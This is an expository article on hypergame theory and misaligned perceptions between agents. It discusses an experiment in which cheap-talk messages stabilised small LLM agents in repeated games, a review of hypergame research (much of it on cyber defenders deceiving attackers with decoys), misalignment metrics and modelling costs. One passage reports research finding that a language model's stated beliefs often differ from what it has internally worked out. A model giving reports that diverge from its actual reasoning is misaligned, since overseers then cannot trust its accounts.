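### Do messages help agents understand each other?

Letting agents talk is an obvious remedy when they misjudge one another, at least where messages arrive reliably. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested the effect of talking on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents running the same model played a game for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they aren't binding.

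The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt like Row and Column's, Snowdrift, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, and Harmony, in which cooperating is always better. Lorè and colleagues also described each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or a matter between friends. In all, 19,200 pairs played.

Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and description, switching clearly fell with messages in 71, showed no clear change in 20, and clearly rose in 5. In all five, the description was about social life or a team.

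Most of the average fall comes from two of the models.

| Model | Average fall in switching (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 |

Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched in more than 90% of rounds. An agent choosing at random would switch at most half the time, so these two were alternating systematically. They did so even in Harmony, where both agents switched every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. Most of those pairs alternated in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. This earned each agent an average of 2.5 points a round instead of the 5 they would each have got by always cooperating. A wrong belief about the partner cannot explain this, because cooperating earns more points in Harmony whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may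 tend not to repeat their last answer.

So for these two models, the messages seem to have mostly stopped an odd habit. In the stag hunt, where beliefs about the partner matter a lot, the two models without the habit changed much less. Gemma's switching fell from 16.7% to 11.5%, and Falcon's stayed almost the same.

The messages increased cooperation in all four games and raised the agents' average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round. This could mean that the agents understood each other better. To see what the latest message contributed, Lorè and colleagues changed only that message in recorded games and calculated how much switching the model's new probabilities implied. Qwen reacted most clearly.

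| What Qwen saw | Fall in expected switching compared with no message (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its partner's real message | 12.9 |
| Its own message, labelled as its partner's | 13.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as its partner's | −8.2 |

Qwen switched less after a real message and more after nonsense attributed to the same partner, so the content mattered. But Qwen's own words reduced switching just as much as its partner's when they were labeled as the partner's. If the message helped by revealing what this particular partner intended, replacing it with Qwen's own should have weakened the effect, unless the two agents usually wrote much the same thing. In Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message, and in Gemma and Granite the latest real message did not reduce switching at all.

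In all four models, the effect of a cooperative or selfish message depended on what the partner had just done, which is some evidence that the models relate words to behaviour. But Lorè and colleagues warn that switching less does not mean playing well, and they did not measure what the agents believed about each other. Their experiment shows that messages make these small models play more steadily, usually with better outcomes, but not that the agents share an understanding of the game. Researchers could test for that by asking each agent to predict its partner's next move before and after reading the message, and checking whether the second prediction is more often right.

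## What do the present frameworks still lack?

Lorè and colleagues recorded what their agents did, but not what game each agent thought it was playing. Hypergames can represent such views, and a growing number of researchers have tried to build them into working agents. In a systematic review of these attempts, Trencsenyi and colleagues found that most fell far short of an agent that could work out how someone else sees a game.

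### How the review chose its papers

Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" in April 2026 and narrowed 380 results down to 49.

| Reason for removing papers | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 29 | 351 |
| Not in English | 18 | 333 |
| Surveys | 8 | 325 |
| Hypergames mentioned only in passing or as a metaphor | 202 | 123 |
| Hypergames used only by an outside analyst | 74 | 49 |

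The last step kept papers in which the hypergame affects what an agent does or how it reasons. It excluded studies that only explain a decision afterwards, such as Bennett and Dando's study of the fall of France.

Of the 49 papers, 36 use multi-level hypergames, which follow Bennett's original approach. Another 11, all in cybersecurity, use Vane's normal form, and the other two combine both approaches. More than half of the 49 are about cybersecurity, probably because defenders often try to deceive attackers, for instance with decoy computers.

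Nearly half of the papers (22) are purely theoretical. They describe an algorithm or work through a case but don't include a running system. Only three set out the agent's architecture, or how it turns observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions. Most of the others assume a rational decision-maker whose payoffs or subjective game are already given. They specify how the agent acts on its view of the game, but not how it forms that view or notices that it is wrong.

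The search also used only one term in one database, so it missed a lot of relevant work. The 49 papers include neither the misinformation games of Varsos and colleagues nor Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams, although both model players who see different games. The counts therefore describe only the part of the research on misaligned perceptions that uses the name "hypergame".

The totals also contain small errors. The text calls the 380 results "unique", although 29 duplicates were then removed, and it once refers to 44 reviewed papers. It counts 12 experimental and 15 practical papers, but the tables listing every paper contain 15 and 12.

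### Languages and software

To use a hypergame, an agent needs it in a form that a program can read. Brumley designed a language for this purpose in 2003, along with HYPANT, a program that analyses hypergames using Fraser and Hipel's method. For each subjective game, the user lists the players, their options and their rankings of the outcomes. (Trencsenyi describes the language as based on XML, a common format for structured data, but Brumley considered XML and decided against it.)

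In the first version of Brumley's program, HYPANT, the user left out any option that a player didn't know about. The program then had trouble matching outcomes between games, so its analysis usually went wrong. Brumley solved this by letting the user mark such an option with a question mark instead of "taken" or "not taken". HYPANT can therefore record that France did not see the Ardennes attack, but the user has to supply this information and type in every game by hand. The program also doesn't check that the games are consistent with each other, for example that they have the same players.

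HAT, a later program that the review traces to Gibson's *Applied Hypergame Theory for Network Defense* (2013), uses Vane's normal form. It can run a game repeatedly and update beliefs, but it represents only one player's viewpoint at a time and, like HYPANT, can't generate hypergames. In *Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Systems*, Umodu studied how HAT could help an administrator defend a network that controls physical equipment.

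Other fields have languages that agents can use during play. A program can use the Game Description Language (GDL) to read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing. Its extension GDL-III also covers what players know. Trencsenyi and colleagues suggest borrowing from it, but a GDL description gives one set of rules for everybody. A hypergame language would need to hold several conflicting descriptions and record who believes each one. Temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, is another possible source. *Trust and Deception in Hypergame Theory* (2019) uses it to define trust, misperception and deception formally. Several papers in the review also combine hypergames with temporal logic, but none provides a hypergame language in which an agent could reason about its next move.

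Trencsenyi's own language does the most to remove the manual work. The user writes short logical statements, such as which options a player has and the payoffs for each pair of actions. A solver then generates the subjective games that satisfy these constraints and combines them into hypergames. But the language handles only two players who each choose once, and it carries nothing over between rounds. A player can overlook a real action but can't believe in one that doesn't exist, and everyone knows who is playing. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that had to look one another up and sometimes counted on files their partners did not have. Those agents would break all of these restrictions.

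### One outcome, sixteen explanations

The solver is meant to find beliefs that would make an observed outcome rational. Trencsenyi demonstrates it on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Players who care only about their own payoffs defect, so mutual cooperation needs an explanation. He takes four possible attitudes from the sociologist Tom Burns.

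| Attitude | Outcomes from best to worst | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Exploit, both cooperate, both defect, be exploited | Defect | Defect |
| Hostile | Exploit, both defect, both cooperate, be exploited | Defect | Defect |
| Altruistic | Be exploited, both cooperate, both defect, exploit | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperative | Both cooperate, exploit, both defect, be exploited | Cooperate | Defect |

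Row and Column have the cooperative ranking.

For mutual cooperation to be a strong equilibrium, it must be an equilibrium in both players' subjective games. Each player must therefore be altruistic or cooperative, and must think that the other is altruistic or cooperative. This gives four possible subjective games for each player, and 4 × 4 = 16 second-level hypergames. Both players are right about each other in four of these, exactly one is right in eight, and both are wrong in four. Seeing two players cooperate therefore doesn't tell us whether they understand each other.

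The number 16 depends on which equilibria and rankings the analyst allows. If a weak equilibrium is enough, the number rises to 36, because an altruist may also cooperate while expecting the other to defect. If we still require a strong equilibrium but allow every ranking without ties, 12 of the 24 possible rankings put mutual cooperation above exploiting the other player. Each player then has 12 × 12 = 144 possible subjective games, and 144 × 144 = 20,736 hypergames fit the outcome. The original list is short mainly because it allows only four attitudes.

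The same four attitudes can also explain every other outcome. Each player has one attitude and attributes one to the other, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible second-level hypergames.

| Outcome | Hypergames in which it is a strong equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 16 |
| Both defect | 81 |
| Only the first player cooperates | 4 |
| Only the second player cooperates | 4 |

No single result could show the approach was wrong. That is acceptable for a procedure that looks for possible explanations, but choosing among them requires more data.

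In this example, asking each player two questions would be enough to identify the hypergame. If the other player defected, an altruistic player would cooperate, while a cooperative one would defect. So an experimenter could ask each player what they would do if the other defected, and how they think the other would answer that question. The four answers, each either "cooperate" or "defect", distinguish 2⁴ = 16 cases, which is the number of hypergames. Paying players for correct predictions, and sometimes making them carry out their stated plans, would give them a reason to answer carefully.

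Watching the same two players for longer might not help. If both always cooperate, nobody sees how either would respond to defection. If the players could have a wider range of attitudes, the experimenter would also have to vary the payoffs and see when each player switches.

Questions can also change the beliefs they are supposed to measure. When an experimenter asks Bob what he would do if Ann played Scissors, Bob learns that Scissors exists. The experimenter would do better to ask him to list the possible moves.

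AI agents are easier to question than people, because researchers can question a copy of an agent without disturbing the original. They can also record an agent's beliefs at every decision. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) does this in a game where some players are secretly werewolves. It scores how well an agent's suspicions match the players' true roles and, separately, whether its votes follow those suspicions. Similar records of what an agent thinks its partner wants would rule out many hypergames. But Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's stated beliefs often differ from what it has worked out internally, so researchers would need to check the answers against behaviour.

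### Where an agent's estimate comes from

An agent usually can't question its opponent in this way mid-game, so it must estimate how the opponent sees the game some other way. Trencsenyi and colleagues report that researchers working with Vane's normal form still have no general method for filling in the table during play.

False beliefs may be easier to identify in cybersecurity than in most settings. A defender who sets up a decoy knows which false belief she wants the attacker to have, though she still has to guess whether the decoy has worked. When a person and an AI system misunderstand each other by accident, they may not know that there is a false belief to look for.

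*Hypergame Models for Cyber Defense in a Purple Team Setting* (Whitney, 2025) combined hypergames with empirical data and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use. A defender can use general records like this catalogue to list what an attacker might do, but she can't learn from them which techniques a particular attacker has overlooked or what he believes about her defences.

The opponent's past moves are more specific, but a player has to interpret them. In the swap-learning example, Column may defect either because it likes exploiting cooperators or because it expects Row to defect.

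Trencsenyi suggests using a language model to translate ordinary descriptions into his logical language. This could save a lot of manual work, but the description reflects how its writer sees the game. If Row wrongly describes Column as an exploiter, even a perfect translation preserves the mistake. A language model that fills in missing details may also add a mistake of its own, since Liu and colleagues found that such models expect people to be more rational than they are.

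An agent could instead consider several candidate games and update their probabilities, as an interactive POMDP does. Trencsenyi and colleagues recommend combining hypergames with probabilities in this way and note that few papers have tried it. The agent can then be unsure whether Column is an exploiter, and change its mind. But its candidate games can include only moves it has thought of, so if the opponent knows a move that the agent does not, none of the candidates will be right.

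### Measuring how far apart two views are

To know whether communication or training has helped, researchers also need a way to measure how much two players' views differ. When Trencsenyi and colleagues write about misalignment between agents, they cite a score from Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. For two agents and one subject, or "problem area", the score is

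c(g₁, g₂) × √(w₁w₂).

Here g₁ and g₂ are the agents' goals, c is how much those goals conflict, and w₁ and w₂ are how much each agent cares about the subject. All the numbers lie between 0 and 1. For larger groups, Kierans and colleagues average the score over all pairs of agents and then over all subjects.

Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shop, its customer and its recommendation system. The customer wants cheap, convenient groceries and also wants to avoid impulse purchases, while the recommendation system tries to maximise what the customer spends. With the values the researchers assign, the score is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. Scoring each area separately is useful because the same agents can want compatible things in one area and incompatible things in another.

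But the formula doesn't include the agents' beliefs. Suppose an analyst describes Row and Column as having the same goal, finishing their joint project. Identical goals have no conflict by definition, so the score is zero, which Kierans and colleagues interpret as perfect alignment. Yet both agents defect because each is wrong about the other. The score might be higher if the analyst described their goals differently, but it would not change when the agents learned the truth about each other and began to cooperate.

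The limitation also affects Kierans and colleagues' second example, in which a self-driving car unexpectedly meets a pedestrian. Both want to avoid a collision, so the score would be zero if their goals were treated as identical. Kierans and colleagues get a positive score by assuming that the two may disagree about how to avoid it. But a car and a pedestrian could agree completely and still collide if each misjudged which way the other was about to move.

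A measure of perception would have to compare beliefs directly. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) does so for agents searching a grid for a target, each of which gives every cell a probability of containing it. For two agents with beliefs b₁ and b₂, let m be the average of the two distributions. The distance between them, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

½ Σ b₁ ln(b₁/m) + ½ Σ b₂ ln(b₂/m),

where each sum runs over all the cells. It is zero if the beliefs are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have nothing in common.

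The same formula can measure the distance between beliefs about a player. Column knows that it is not an exploiter. If Row thinks there is a 50% chance that Column is one, the distance between their beliefs is 31% of the maximum. The distance rises to 76% if Row thinks the chance is 90%, and to 100% if Row is certain.

*The Cost of Consensus* measures accuracy separately from agreement, by the probability agents assign to the target's true location, because agents can agree and all be wrong. Hypergames need the same distinction, because two players with identical subjective games have no misaligned perceptions but may share a misperception of the base game.

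This distance covers only one belief at a time. If Row learns Column's true preferences but Column still thinks Row is an exploiter, their beliefs about Column match. The remaining error appears only when researchers compare their beliefs about Row. Researchers would need a separate comparison for what each player thinks the other believes. The formula also requires both players to consider the same possibilities. Entering a zero for Bob's belief in Scissors would treat a move he has never thought of as one he has ruled out.

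*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) compares a broader set of beliefs. It gives the same model the same task in different harnesses, which are the programs that control what the model sees and does. It then measures how far the model's reports differ in five respects:

- the state of the task, including its risks and whether a failure is recoverable,
- how the task might fail,
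- which constraints apply and whether the agent has met them,
- numerical forecasts, and
- the recommended next action.

Reporting the five distances separately shows where two views differ, which a single total would hide. To be used with hypergames, the list would also need to cover each player's options, preferences, and beliefs about the others.

Even a complete list would not show which differences matter. In their original game, Row and Column each get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so if correcting Row's mistake about Column's preferences would lead them to cooperate, each loses 3 points through that mistake. If the mistake is about an option that nobody would ever use, neither player loses anything. Researchers could therefore also report how much the players lose through their mistakes, but the loss depends on which equilibrium the researchers assume the players would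 reach with full information. Row and Column, for example, could still end up in the equilibrium where both defect.

### Testing the models against one another

These models still lack a full comparison of how well they predict behaviour on the same data, which would help someone choose between them. Whitney made a partial comparison by building five hypergame models of cyber attacks and comparing the two main hypergame formats. Over the successive stages of an attack, an ordinary Nash equilibrium did as well as the hypergame strategies.

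The result comes from one master's thesis about one kind of conflict, and it concerns which strategy performs well. A strategy can perform well even if the model behind it describes the opponent badly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium mix breaks even on average, whatever the opponent believes. Still, the result suggests that a hypergame's extra detail doesn't automatically lead to better decisions.

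Simulations can't settle the question either, because the designer decides how the simulated opponent thinks. *Foureye* (2021) models an attacker and a network's defender who hold different and uncertain views of their conflict. If the simulated attacker perceives the game as the defender's model assumes, the defender has an advantage that it may not have against a real attacker.

Researchers could test these models more strongly by creating a known misperception and checking which model predicts how the players then act. This is awkward with people, because lying to participants raises ethical problems, and warning everyone that their information may be wrong brings the experiment closer to an ordinary Bayesian game with a common prior. It is easier with AI agents, since researchers can give each agent a different description of the game. They could fit each model to some of the games and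 compare its predictions with how the agents play the rest. This would guard against models that are flexible enough to explain any result afterwards.

The test would have to include situations where the models make different predictions. If players are wrong only about payoffs, a hypergame and a Bayesian game can give the same prediction. Moves that surprise a player are more informative. When Ann first plays Scissors, an experiment could record whether Bob starts using the move himself or treats it as her mistake, and whether his reaction depends on how he came to leave Scissors out.

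### Cost and the case for simpler models

Full hypergames quickly become too large to write down. Each level multiplies the number of games by the number of players, so five players at level 3 need 5³ = 125 games. If each player has four actions, every game has 4⁵ = 1,024 outcomes. Each game must include all five players' rankings of those outcomes, which comes to 640,000 entries across the 125 games.

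Searching for the right hypergame is harder still. In a two-player game with three actions each, there are nine outcomes and 9! = 362,880 ways to rank them without ties. A subjective game contains a ranking for each player, so each player could have any of about 130 billion subjective games, even if everyone agrees on the actions. Trencsenyi reports that his solver remains tractable in his two examples, but he gives no running times, and both examples are heavily restricted. The prisoner's dilemma example allows only four attitudes, and the fall of France example uses fixed preferences.

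Researchers who build working systems usually use a simplified form of hypergame. Trencsenyi and colleagues count 9 of 15 practical applications that do so, but their tables list only 12 practical papers, which would make it 9 of 12. By the same tables, 7 of the 15 experimental papers and none of the 22 theoretical ones use a simplified form.

Seven of the nine practical papers use Vane's hypergame expected utility, and two of these combine it with a multi-level hypergame. Of the other two, one keeps the subjective games but drops the hierarchy of beliefs, and the other gives its agents private views without a full hypergame. The frequent use of Vane's formula may partly reflect the habits of one field, since all seven papers are about cybersecurity and four come from the same group of researchers.

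A simple model may be enough for a single decision. Row should cooperate if it thinks the probability that Column will cooperate is above one half, whatever Column's reasons. Row can estimate that one probability from far less data than it would need to choose among 16 hypergames, let alone 20,736.

Column's reasons start to matter when Row wants to change its behavior. Telling Column that Row is willing to cooperate might solve the problem if Column defects because it thinks Row is an exploiter, but it won't help if Column defects because it likes exploiting cooperators. A network defender deciding where to put a decoy may therefore need only a forecast of the attacker's next move, while an AI assistant trying to clear up a misunderstanding needs to know which belief is wrong.
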